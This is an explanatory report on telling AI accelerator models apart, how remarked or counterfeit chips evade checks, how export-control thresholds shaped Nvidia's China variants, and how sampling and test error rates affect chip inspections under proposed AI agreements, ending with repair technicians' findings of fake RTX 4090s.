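# Confirming the model of an AI accelerator chip and detecting remarked or counterfeit chips

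## What distinguishes one accelerator model from another

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, especially multiplying large matrices. Nvidia makes the best-known ones, sold under model names such as A100, H100 and B200, and their prices reach tens of thousands of dollars each. Confirming the model of an accelerator means establishing that it is the one stated on its label, in its software and in its paperwork. Buyers have always wanted to know this. Customs officers and export inspectors have also needed to know it since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Inspectors would need to know it too under any agreement that capped the computing power a country or company may hold.

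The electronics trade uses "counterfeit" for any part whose seller misrepresents its maker, model, grade or history. One kind is the remarked chip, a genuine part whose markings someone has replaced so that it passes for another model. A counterfeit can therefore contain genuine silicon, and a counterfeit accelerator may even contain the same silicon as the model the buyer expected. Nvidia, for example, builds the H100, H800, H200 and H20 from one chip design, although they differ greatly in performance.

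### From the die to the board

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The H100's die, called GH100, has an area of 814 square millimetres and contains 80 billion transistors (Nvidia, 2022). Most of that area consists of copies of one block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM), which is the chip's basic compute unit. Each SM has four tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step and do nearly all of the computation in AI. A complete GH100 has 144 SMs, 60 megabytes of cache and twelve memory controllers.

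Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are memory chips piled on top of one another, sit next to the die. Each stack connects to two of the controllers on the die. The die, the stacks and the substrate beneath them make up the package, which the factory handles as one part. Nobody can swap an HBM stack the way they would swap a memory stick in a desktop computer. The package goes on a board with power circuits, connectors and a small memory chip that stores firmware, the software that sets the board's clock speeds and power limits. Nvidia sells data-centre boards in two main shapes: the SXM module, which lies flat in a purpose-built server, and the PCIe card, which fits a standard slot. A fast link called NVLink joins one accelerator to another.

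Markings exist at each of these levels. The die sits face down, so removing the heat sink exposes the back of the silicon, where the manufacturer engraves or prints a chip designation with date and lot codes. The board has a label with a part number and a serial number, and the firmware memory holds another copy of such details that software can read. Recent data-centre dies also contain an identifier that the factory fixes in the silicon. Only this identifier is part of the circuits, so a forger with the right tools can change the other markings without altering the circuits.

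### How one die becomes several products

A die as large as GH100 is close to the biggest that a chip factory can print, and many have a flaw somewhere. Scrapping every flawed die would cost too much, so the manufacturer tests each one, permanently disables the bad blocks by setting fuses (one-time switches on the die), and sorts the dies by what still works. This process is called binning. In the specifications that Nvidia published in 2022, no H100 has all 144 units; the SXM version has 132 and the PCIe version has 114. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide on a cloud vendor's blog, describes the PCIe version as a way to sell dies that cannot run 132 units reliably. That is plausible, but the blog is weak evidence of how Nvidia sorts its dies.

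The number of enabled units does not settle the speed. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, all of them at Nvidia, set out the arithmetic behind a rated figure:

peak speed = enabled SMs × operations per SM per clock cycle × maximum clock of the tensor cores

For the H100 SXM and 16-bit numbers, this is 132 compute units × 4,096 operations per unit per cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second, or 989.4 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS). The H100 NVL also has 132 units, but *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives its peak as 835 TFLOPS. The formula then implies a maximum clock of about 1.54 billion cycles per second, compared with 1.83 billion for the SXM. An inspector could not tell the two cards apart by counting compute units.

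The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has lost much more. Nvidia never disclosed its unit count, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* estimated it at 78 from an entry in Geekbench, a public benchmark database. At the H100's speed per unit, 78 units would give about 585 TFLOPS in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148, which is 85 percent below the H100. The limit must fall on the tensor cores themselves, which seem to run at about a quarter of their normal rate, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which bypasses them, has dropped only by about a third, from the H100's 67 TFLOPS to 44. The missing units would cause roughly that loss by themselves, and a much slower clock would have made it larger. The H20's 64-bit arithmetic has almost gone, at 1 TFLOPS against the H100's 34. Whether fuses or firmware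 impose such limits matters, because an owner can sometimes rewrite firmware but cannot undo a set fuse.

Memory is the third thing that Nvidia varies. The standard H100 uses five of six possible HBM stacks, which leaves two of the twelve memory controllers unused. Lynskey's unofficial reference, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, describes one stack on the 80 GB card as disabled, which suggests that an image of the package from above could show six stacks on a card that uses five. The H200 uses the same die with newer and larger memory. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of power limits on the H100 and H200, calls the two cards "very similar except for the memory characteristics".

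Firmware then sets operating conditions such as the power limit. An operator can slow an H100 SXM without physically changing it by lowering its configurable 700-watt limit. Even at full power, the rated clock is a maximum. Pedersen and colleagues sampled an H100 during a long 16-bit matrix multiplication and found that its clock varied between roughly 1.2 and 1.56 billion cycles per second. The mean was 1.35 billion, well below the 1.83 billion in the formula.

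### The models side by side

The table below lists the main data-centre models since 2020. Most of the figures for the A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell generation come from Nvidia's 2022 architecture description, H100 data sheet, H200 product page and article on Blackwell Ultra, the newer design used in the B300. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) supplies the A100's die area. Blackwell's 16-bit speeds come from Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware.

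The Chinese-market models are less well documented. *SMC-AI* (2026), a physics simulation that ran on the A800 and H800, gives their memory. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the A800's link speed. An asterisk marks an estimate, which may come from the parent model, a benchmark entry or an unofficial list.

| Model | Die | Compute units enabled | 16-bit speed without sparsity (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) |
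|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 SXM | GA100, 826 mm² | 108 | 312 | 80 GB HBM2e | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 SXM | GA100 | 108* | 312* | 80 GB | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 SXM | GH100, 814 mm² | 132 | 989 | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H100 PCIe | GH100 | 114 | 756 | 80 GB HBM2e | 2.0 | 600 |
| H100 NVL | GH100 | 132 | 835 | 94 GB HBM3 | 3.9 | 600 |
| H800 SXM | GH100 | 132* | 989* | 80 GB HBM3 | 3.35 | 400* |
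| H200 SXM | GH100 | 132* | 989 | 141 GB HBM3e | 4.8 | 900 |
| H20 | GH100 | 78* | 148 | 96 GB HBM3 | 4.0 | 900 |
| B200 (HGX server board) | two Blackwell dies | 148* | 2,250 | 192 GB HBM3e | 8 | 1,800 |
| B200 (in the GB200 module) | two Blackwell dies | 148 | 2,500 | 192 GB HBM3e | 8 | 1,800 |
| B300 (HGX server board) | two Blackwell Ultra dies | up to 160 | 2,250 | 288 GB HBM3e | 8 | 1,800 |

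No single column separates all the models. The A100 and the A800 differ only in the last column, and the H100 and the H800 differ almost only there. An inspector with one card, and no second card to link it to, could not tell which of the two it was by measuring its arithmetic and memory. The H100 and the H200 differ only in memory. The B200 and the B300 have the same 16-bit speed and use the same kind of server board, but they can be distinguished by memory size and by two measures that the table omits. By Lockwood's figures, the B200 reaches 37 TFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic and the B300 only 1.2, and the B200 is about thirty times as fast in 8-bit integer arithmetic.

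Anyone who checks a chip against published numbers also has to pick the right number. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOPS, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the tensor cores skip half of the values in a matrix when those values are zero. On ordinary dense matrices the H100 reaches half that speed, 989 TFLOPS, so an inspector who missed the asterisk would reject genuine H100s. A newer model can also have a lower published speed than an older one. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists 1,979 TFLOPS for an H100 SXM and 1,671 for an H200 NVL, both with sparsity.

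Specifications can also vary under a single model name. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), written by the operators of a German university cluster, describes a version of the H100 SXM with 94 GB of memory in six stacks and a bandwidth of 2.4 TB/s. A test that expected the common version's 3.35 TB/s would wrongly flag that card as a fake. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) lists a PCIe version of the H800 with 114 units and slower HBM2e memory, like the H100 PCIe. A reseller's copy of the Nvidia data sheet for the DGX B300, a server with eight B300s, gives totals of 2.1 TB of memory and 62 TB/s of bandwidth, or about 263 GB and 7.75 TB/s per chip, rather than the advertised 288 GB and 8 TB/s.

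Published specifications can be unclear even about the number of memory stacks, which should be the easiest feature to check by eye. The text of Nvidia's article on Blackwell Ultra lists eight stacks, but a September 2025 correction note at the bottom lists twelve. The 8,192-bit memory connection suggests eight, since each stack on the H100 accounts for 1,024 bits. An inspector would do better to compare the suspect chip with a reference sample of known origin than to rely on the manufacturer's web page.

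### Total processing performance

US export rules use a single number for a chip's computing power, called total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced it. TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The calculation uses the dense speed, without sparsity. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest product among them.

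The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,830, which is its dense 16-bit speed of 989.4 teraFLOPS multiplied by 16. The 989.4 figure is reliable because it follows from the formula of Pedersen and colleagues and is also half the sparse figure in the data sheet. Eight-bit arithmetic gives the same TPP because it runs twice as fast on half as many bits.

For the H20, multiplying 148 TFLOPS by 16 bits gives 2,368. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites the same 148 TFLOPS in its case against H20 exports, along with 296 for 8-bit integers, which also gives 2,368. The export threshold explains this odd figure. Chiao (2023) calculates in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* that the relevant threshold of 2,400 equals 150 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which puts the H20 1.3 percent below it.

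The H20 also narrowly avoids the 2023 rule's second threshold, which is based on performance density, or TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, the lower tier of controlled chips covers those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, compared with more than 19 for the H100. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" when the H20's specifications first leaked.

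Nvidia's earlier models for China were limited differently from the H20 because the export rule was different. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both an arithmetic speed threshold and a chip-to-chip bandwidth of 600 GB/s. Nvidia therefore kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slowed the links to make the A800 and H800, which Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* describes as cut-down versions of the originals. The 2023 revision removed interconnect bandwidth from the criteria, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip. As a result, the H20 has the full 900 GB/s link but very low arithmetic speed, while the H800 has high arithmetic speed but slower links. An inspector has to know which rule an export-compliant variant was designed to meet, because the rule determined which specification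 Nvidia reduced.

For the newest chips, a TPP calculated from 16-bit speed can be too low. The B200 and B300 both come to 36,000 on that basis, but the B300 also performs about 14,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers without sparsity. Multiplying that by 4 gives 56,000, and the higher figure is the B300's TPP.

### Five kinds of substitution

The ways of passing off one accelerator as another fall into five kinds, and they leave very different amounts of physical evidence.

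An empty replica has the housing, the heat sink and perhaps a convincing label, but no working accelerator inside. It fails as soon as anyone powers it up, though it can still deceive people who don't, such as a buyer who pays cash for a sealed box or an inspector who only counts the units in a rack. Technicians who repair gaming graphics cards have found similar cards.

In the next kind of substitution, the part works but contains a different die from the one its markings indicate, such as an A100 labelled as an H100. These two designs are a generation apart, with different circuits, different compute-unit counts and a threefold difference in 16-bit speed, so almost any electrical test can distinguish them. They are harder to distinguish by size, because the dies measure 826 and 814 square millimetres, and if they have the same proportions their sides differ by only about a fifth of a millimetre.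 Some substitutions of this kind are easier to see. The L20, which Nvidia launched for China together with the H20, uses the AD102 die and ordinary GDDR6 memory, so its package has no HBM stacks.

Inspecting the silicon is little help in identifying a lower grade of the same die. A GH100 with 114 working units has the same dimensions and layout as one with 132, because fused-off units never run but are still on the die. The remaining things to check are the memory type, the board, the speed and whatever the chip reports about itself.

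An export-compliant version of the same die poses the same problem, but the maker has changed it to satisfy a rule and may have changed only the links or only the tensor cores. The H800 is especially hard to tell from the H100 because, if the unofficial figures are right, it has the same number of working units, the same memory and the same arithmetic speed.

Last, a genuine die may sit on an altered board. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware-review outlet, found independent repair shops in China that salvage processors from dead boards and rebuild the cards with more memory than any official Nvidia product has. The reporters also met a buyer in the United States who stripped video cards and shipped the bare processors to Chinese companies. A rebuilt card would correctly pass a test of the die, since the die matches its label. But the board's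 serial number now belongs to a different card or to none, and the memory size appears in no specification table. Adding memory this way suits cards whose memory chips sit separately on the board. It would be far harder for a repair shop to do on an HBM accelerator, where the memory is inside the package.

### Upward and downward

Each kind of substitution can run in two directions, except the empty replica, which can only stand in for something better. Upward substitution presents a weaker part as a stronger one, usually to profit from the price difference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives rough prices of $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100, $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100 and $30,000 to $35,000 for an H200, and IFP puts the H20 at about $12,000. At these prices, a seller who passes off an A100 or an H20 as an H100 gains at least $10,000 per card. The victim is usually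 the buyer, who has a strong incentive to test the card. An operator under inspection might also substitute upward, by moving declared H100s elsewhere and leaving weaker cards or replicas in their place.

Downward substitution presents a stronger part as a weaker one. Buyer and seller are both in on the deception, so neither will complain. A smuggler who declares H100s as H20s gets them past a control that would have stopped them. An operator under a cap on computing power can hide capacity the same way. By TPP, one H100 equals 6.7 H20s, so declaring a thousand H100s as H20s would hide the equivalent of about 5,700 additional H20s. Detection falls entirely to an outsider, who may get only a short visit and a machine that the other party has prepared.

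A speed test can rule out a weaker chip but not a stronger one. A chip cannot run faster than its hardware allows, so a card that reaches 900 TFLOPS on dense 16-bit matrices is not an H20. But a reading of 140 TFLOPS could come from a genuine H20 or from an H100 that its owner has slowed with a tight enough power limit or with software that leaves it idle most of the time.

Which chip is weaker also depends on the task. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but more and faster memory, and generating text with a language model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read the model from memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that the H20 would be over 20 percent faster than the H100 at that task. A buyer who wanted H100s to run a trained model could receive relabelled H20s and be satisfied with their performance for months, until someone tried to train a model on them.

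US export law already focuses more on detecting chips that exceed their declared specifications than on detecting those that fall short. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case licences for sales of the H200 to China, requires a laboratory to confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory size are "at or below" the declared values. A B200 declared as an H200 would fail this check, but an H20 declared as an H200 would pass all four parts of it.

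## What verification proposals ask of a chip check, and how test errors change the result

Several researchers have proposed ways for countries to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. In most of these schemes, inspectors examine a random sample of accelerators, mainly to learn where the chips are and what their owners have run on them. Few of the proposals include a check of the chip's model, although several depend on knowing it.

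### What inspectors would do with a sampled chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for detecting large training runs. Each accelerator would occasionally log a fingerprint of the AI system it was training, and inspectors would later read the logs of a sample of chips, which could be done in the data centre or at a neutral site. An inspector would first confirm that the chip's serial number matched the one requested, which shows that the owner still has that chip. The inspector would then read the log and look for signs of physical tampering with the logging, but would not measure what the chip can do.

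*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes inspections modeled on nuclear safeguards, under which states declare their material and inspectors check the declarations on site. Inspectors would name a random set of chip identifiers, and the operator would have to produce those chips. Inspectors would also count the chips in server rooms, read some identifiers to find undeclared hardware, and examine a sample for tampering. States would have to declare their chips' technical specifications, but none of these inspections would compare a chip with its declared specifications.

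Two verification proposals rely heavily on chip identifiers, but a forger can change a serial number on a label or in firmware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume an opponent with a state's resources and conclude that basic serial numbers "are not adversarially robust". Their inspectors would count chips, match identifiers and check for tampering. Instead of a serial number, the identifier might be a secret key inside the chip, or a circuit whose response differs from chip to chip because of tiny manufacturing variations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also want identifiers that are hard to fake. Inspectors would use them to trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and would inspect chips for tampering where the built-in protections could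 not rule it out.

The most recent proposal, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), concerns US export controls. It would have inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample, look for tampering with the labels and make sure that the equipment works. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and confirming them with attestation, a cryptographically signed statement that a running chip makes about its identity and firmware.

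Only *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explicitly lists the chip model among the things to check. In its proposal, inspectors would catalogue identifiers, read activity logs, look for tampering, compare the site's total computing speed with a limit, and confirm that only approved chip models were in use. The paper covers the last check in one line and gives no method for it.

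### Taking the model from a record

In most of these schemes, the inspector would find a chip's model by looking up its identifier in a register. This works if the factory recorded the chip correctly and the inspector reads an identifier fixed in the silicon. If the inspector reads a label instead, the lookup gives the model of whichever chip the label came from. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could move an identifier from one chip to another, or hand over a replica carrying the right identifiers.

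Tampering checks would not catch an owner who puts an H20 label on an H100, because relabeling doesn't require opening the package. Shavit expects these checks to work against attacks on a chip's security hardware, because most such attacks damage the hardware in ways that are nearly impossible to hide.

Two suggestions come closer to testing the hardware itself. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors test a few randomly chosen new chips to confirm that they implement the agreed design. Baker and colleagues list a related open research problem, which is to check whether a scan of a chip's circuits matches the code that describes its design. Either check would help to catch a die of the wrong design, but wouldn't reliably separate an H100 from an H20, because they share a die design. Factory tests could also supply chips of known origin for later comparison.

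Misidentifying a chip's model would undermine several of the proposed rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. Authorities would locate chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence work and inspections of suspect sites, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. These measures address where chips are and how their owners use them, but applying the limit also requires knowing each chip's model. By total processing performance, 100 H20s equal about 15 H100s and would be allowed, while 100 H100s labelled as H20s would be about six times the limit.

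Shavit's sampling plan has the same weakness. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a year-long training run of about 10^25 operations among 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to sample 771 chips a year. That number depends on the speed of each chip, because a run on faster chips uses fewer of them, so a random sample is less likely to include one. If the owner had declared all 100,000 as H20s, Shavit's equation would give only about 114 samples, and the real chance of catching the run would be about 29 percent.

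### How many chips to test

Baker gives a simple formula for the size of a sample. Suppose that M of a site's N chips are substitutes. A chip picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − M/N, and n such picks all turn out genuine with probability (1 − M/N)^n. If P is the wanted chance of finding at least one substitute, then

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − M/N)

For a 90 percent chance of detection when 10 percent of the chips are substitutes, n is 22. This number depends on the share of substitutes and barely on how many chips the site has, so 22 is enough for a thousand accelerators or a million. Baker's formula slightly overstates the number needed because it treats each pick as independent, as if inspectors put every chip back before choosing the next. At a site with 100 chips, ten of them substitutes, 20 would be enough.

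Inspectors must check many more chips to detect a violation that involves a small share of them. Baker considers a world with 2.5 billion AI chips in which a serious violation uses between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90 percent chance of catching it, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year if the violation used 10,000 chips, or 58,000 if it used 100,000.

All these figures assume that an inspector who picks a substitute will recognise it. A real test has a miss rate, the share of substituted chips that it passes. If d is the share that it catches, then a random chip exposes the substitution with probability d × M/N, and the formula becomes

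n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − d × M/N)

The table gives the sample needed for a 90 percent chance of detection.

| Share of substitutes that the test catches (d) | Sample if 10% of chips are substitutes | Sample if 1% are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 230 |
| 90% | 25 | 255 |
| 50% | 45 | 460 |
| 10% | 230 | 2,302 |

A test with a 10 percent miss rate therefore adds only three chips to the sample, but a poor test adds many more, because the sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the test's detection rate. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors handling a thousand chips each. If the test missed half of the relevant chips, about twice as many inspectors would be needed.

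Shavit's equation contains a factor that works like d. It is the chance that a chip used in a training run has logged at least one fingerprint by the time of the inspection. This chance is 95 percent if chips log once every ten days on average and inspections cover thirty-day periods. The factor accounts for empty logs but not for an inspector misidentifying the chip.

The value of d also depends on the direction of the substitution. A speed test cannot rule out a stronger chip, so its d could be close to 1 for H20s sold as H100s and zero for H100s declared as H20s. A laboratory that measured d on weak chips labeled as stronger ones would learn very little about how the test performs in an arms-control inspection, where the concern is strong chips declared as weaker ones.

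Large samples are also a practical problem. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that US authorities request particular chips at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to an embassy or consulate. Their aim is to confirm the chips' location, but this would also suit a model check, since inspectors could use their own test machine instead of one the owner had prepared. They expect the requests to add little to the replacements that data centres already make. One US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its chips a year, or nine in 2,000. That would be true only for very small samples. Sending in 22 of 2,000 chips would remove more than twice as many as that centre's yearly rate would replace, and sending in 230 would remove about 25 times as many.

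### False alarms

A test can also flag genuine chips. Suppose it does so 1 percent of the time, which sounds low. If inspectors test 230 chips at a site where every chip is genuine, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^230 ≈ 90 percent

With a sample of 22, the chance of a false accusation is 20 percent. A weak test requires inspectors to take a large sample, which makes false accusations more likely.

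An alarm from such a test is almost no evidence of cheating. If d is 10 percent and a tenth of the chips are substitutes, a test of 230 chips would produce at least one alarm about 99 percent of the time for a cheating operator and 90 percent of the time for an honest one. Counting alarms instead of reacting to the first helps only somewhat, because the honest site averages 2.3 alarms and the dishonest site 4.4. If inspectors acted only on five or more alarms, they would still accuse about 8 percent of honest operators and would catch only 44 percent of cheating ones.

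The better remedy is to run a second, stronger test on each chip that the first one flags. At an honest site, only two or three chips would usually need it, so it can be slow and expensive. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine chips, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the chance of a false accusation across 230 chips falls from 90 percent to about 2 percent. However, the two tests together miss a few more substitutes than the first test alone. If the second test confirms 90 percent of the substitutes that the first one flags, the combined d falls from 10 to 9 percent, and the sample has to grow from 230 to 255 chips.

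The strength of the second test depends on what the inspected party will accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules through hardware, rates on-site inspection as something governments could deploy now, though it would take a lot of labour. The survey also cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level of assurance includes destroying sample hardware to examine it. They considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

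### Errors that many chips share

The formula with d assumes that the test has an independent chance of catching each substitute. That assumption rarely holds when an operator is cheating, because an operator who finds a good way to disguise one chip will use it on all of them. If the disguise always defeats the test, d is zero for every substitute at the site, and inspectors could test the entire inventory without finding one.

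An average catch rate can hide a forgery method that always defeats the test. Suppose that a test catches 90 percent of substitutes in trials, and that an operator has disguised a tenth of the chips at a site. If the misses are random, checking 25 chips gives a 90 percent chance of detection, and checking 49 gives 99 percent. If instead one forger in ten has a method that always defeats the test, and the test catches every other forger's work, checking 25 chips gives about an 84 percent chance, and no sample size can raise it above 90 percent. Anyone who reports a catch rate for a chip test therefore has to say how many forgery methods were tried, as well as how many chips.

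False alarms can cluster in the same way. A test that expected the memory size of the common H100 would flag every 94 GB H100 at the German university cluster. Testing more chips from that site would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Comparing them with a genuine chip of the same version would correct it.

A second test helps against a shared error only if the forger must defeat something different to pass it. Reading the serial number through software after reading it from the label adds little, since someone who can forge one copy may well be able to forge the other. Attestation is a more distinct test because the forger would also need the chip's secret key. If one forger in ten could beat the first test, one in ten could beat the second, and the two skills were unrelated, only one in a hundred could beat both. In practice the share is probably higher, because the skills are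 likely to go together. A state that can extract keys from a chip can also print labels.

Avellar and Grunewald do not specify which chips should go on to the second test, attestation. If inspectors request it only when a serial number looks wrong, they will miss well-made forgeries. To catch these, inspectors would have to pick some chips for attestation at random, whatever their serial numbers showed. By the formula, 25 randomly chosen chips would be enough if attestation caught 90 percent of substitutes and a tenth of the chips were substitutes.

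Some checks don't involve the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" ways to verify an agreement, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They argue that these can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. Relabelling several thousand accelerators would involve technicians, shippers and record-keepers, any of whom could reveal it even if the labels were perfect. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, so inspectors could not assign a value of d to these checks.

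## Counterfeit graphics cards found by repair technicians

Since 2024, repair technicians in the United States, China and Russia have documented forged Nvidia processors in cards sold as the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card. Nvidia launched the real card in 2022 with a die called AD102. Under the heat sink of the fakes, the technicians found a different die with "AD102" engraved on it, usually a GA102, the equivalent die from the previous generation. Most of these technicians film their work, and technology news sites report on the videos. The technicians spotted the fakes by eye, sometimes with a microscope, so their experience is a fair guide to what an inspector could see on site.

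Nvidia also uses both dies in data-centre cards. The A40 has a GA102, and the newer L40 has an AD102. The two cards have the same size, power draw and memory capacity, so a forger could try the same trick with them.

### Two dies of nearly the same size

By Nvidia's figures, the GA102 has an area of 628.4 square millimetres and the AD102 has 608.5. If both were square, their sides would be about 25 millimetres long and differ by 0.4 millimetres, too little to notice when looking at one chip alone. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon sold a fake RTX 4090 FrankenGPU* describes a cruder fake from January 2024 that used the chip and board of an RTX 4080. That card's die measures 379 square millimetres, so if it were square, each side would be about 5 millimetres shorter than the AD102's.

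The two dies are very different internally. The AD102 has 76.3 billion transistors, while the GA102 has 28.3 billion. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090, which uses the AD102, at 165 TFLOPS in dense 16-bit matrix arithmetic, and the RTX 3090 Ti, its top gaming card with a GA102, at 80. Any reasonable speed test would therefore expose a working GA102 passed off as an AD102.

Sources disagree on whether a GA102 could run on an RTX 4090's board. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes the GA102 and the RTX 4090's own die as pin-compatible, meaning that their electrical contacts match. *Almost perfect forgery*, a report by the German news site heise online, says that the board has different wiring and that the combination only looks like a working card. A card that doesn't run couldn't fool a buyer who plugs it in.

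Forgers can also build fakes around genuine parts, because the Chinese workshops that move processors from gaming cards to new boards have no use for the old boards and coolers. TweakTown's *GPU scam warning* (2025) reports that scammers sell these leftovers to the public, while heise online's *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards* treats them only as a plausible source of the fakes. If the fakes do come from these leftovers, forgers would not have to fake the stickers and the box.

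### Six reports, from 2024 to October 2026

In 2024 Northwest Repair, a shop in Kentucky, opened an Asus TUF RTX 4090 that still had its protective film. Someone had polished the original marking off a GA102, the graphics chip used in the RTX 3080 Ti, and engraved a new one with a laser. The memory chips were fake too. At least one held 256 megabytes instead of 2 gigabytes, according to TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam*, and they were not GDDR6X, the fast type that the RTX 4090 uses. The solder also differed from the factory's. Tom's Hardware concluded that the forger had never meant the card to work.

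One small component in the wrong place on the substrate beneath the die identified it. Nvidia surrounds each die with tiny components, mostly capacitors that steady its power supply. Their arrangement differs between designs, and polishing the die does not change it.

The components on the substrate also identified two cards as counterfeits in March 2025, when they appeared on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The cards, one of them a Palit model, looked exactly like genuine ones from the outside, and their circuit boards matched too. Someone had sanded and re-engraved the dies, but the components at the top right of the substrate were those of a GA102. Uniko's Hardware, a hardware news account, noted that the dots at the corners were also in the GA102's positions. Neither card worked. TechSpot reported that the memory chips on the Palit card had no labels and that its buyer had paid 3,800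 yuan (about $530), a price low enough to be a warning sign.

In June 2025, a Chinese technician known as Brother Zhang received four faulty RTX 4090s from a customer who had paid about $1,390 for each. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* reports that three were fakes with dies from the RTX 3090 or 3080, and none of the three would run. A real RTX 4090 has a square QR code in the very bottom-left corner of the substrate, while the older cards have it slightly higher. The first two fakes had the code in the higher position. The first also had fake memory, and the second had scars on the die where someone had worked on the surface. The third had a green substrate, unlike a real RTX 4090, and the metal frame around its die was too thin and not properly attached. The fourth card was real and ran again after Zhang replaced two memory chips and some capacitors.

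In April 2026, Northwest Repair received the forgery that came closest to fooling an expert. A customer had bought the card, an Asus ROG Strix, on eBay from someone who claimed to have found it in a pallet of Amazon returns. It produced no picture, no test bench detected it, and the technician measured many short circuits. Those symptoms usually mean that someone has removed the die and memory to sell them, but here everything seemed to be in place. The die was marked with the correct designation, AD102-300-A1, and the dark compound around it was intact, though a little darker than usual. The technician, who goes by Tony, at first attributed the colour to heavy use.

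Tony changed his mind after he used a microscope and saw a spot of glue, some missing components and a solder pad that looked different from its neighbours. He also saw that someone had shaved the tops of the memory chips and engraved them again. Sources differ on what the die was. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* concludes that there is no way to know. Club386's *This fake Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 looks scarily convincing* reports that Tony compared the die with a GA102 from an RTX 3090 and that they looked exactly the same apart from the engraving. heise also used the capacitors to identify it as an older die. The match is good evidence of the die's generation, but it doesn't show which card the die came from.

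Tony thought only a factory could have done such clean work. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article disagreed, because mounting chips takes much less skill when they never have to work. The reader has a point, since neat soldering on a nonfunctional card does not prove that the forger could have built a working one.

Two months later Brother Zhang bought a broken RTX 4090 for 1,500 yuan, about $220, and found that its die was plastic. A close look should have exposed the fake, because the lettering was in the wrong font and the code on the die implied a 2030 manufacturing date. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) also lists misplaced capacitors and a missing QR code. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* reported that the die felt unusually smooth and had no adhesive around it, and that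 scrap memory chips filled the rest of the board.

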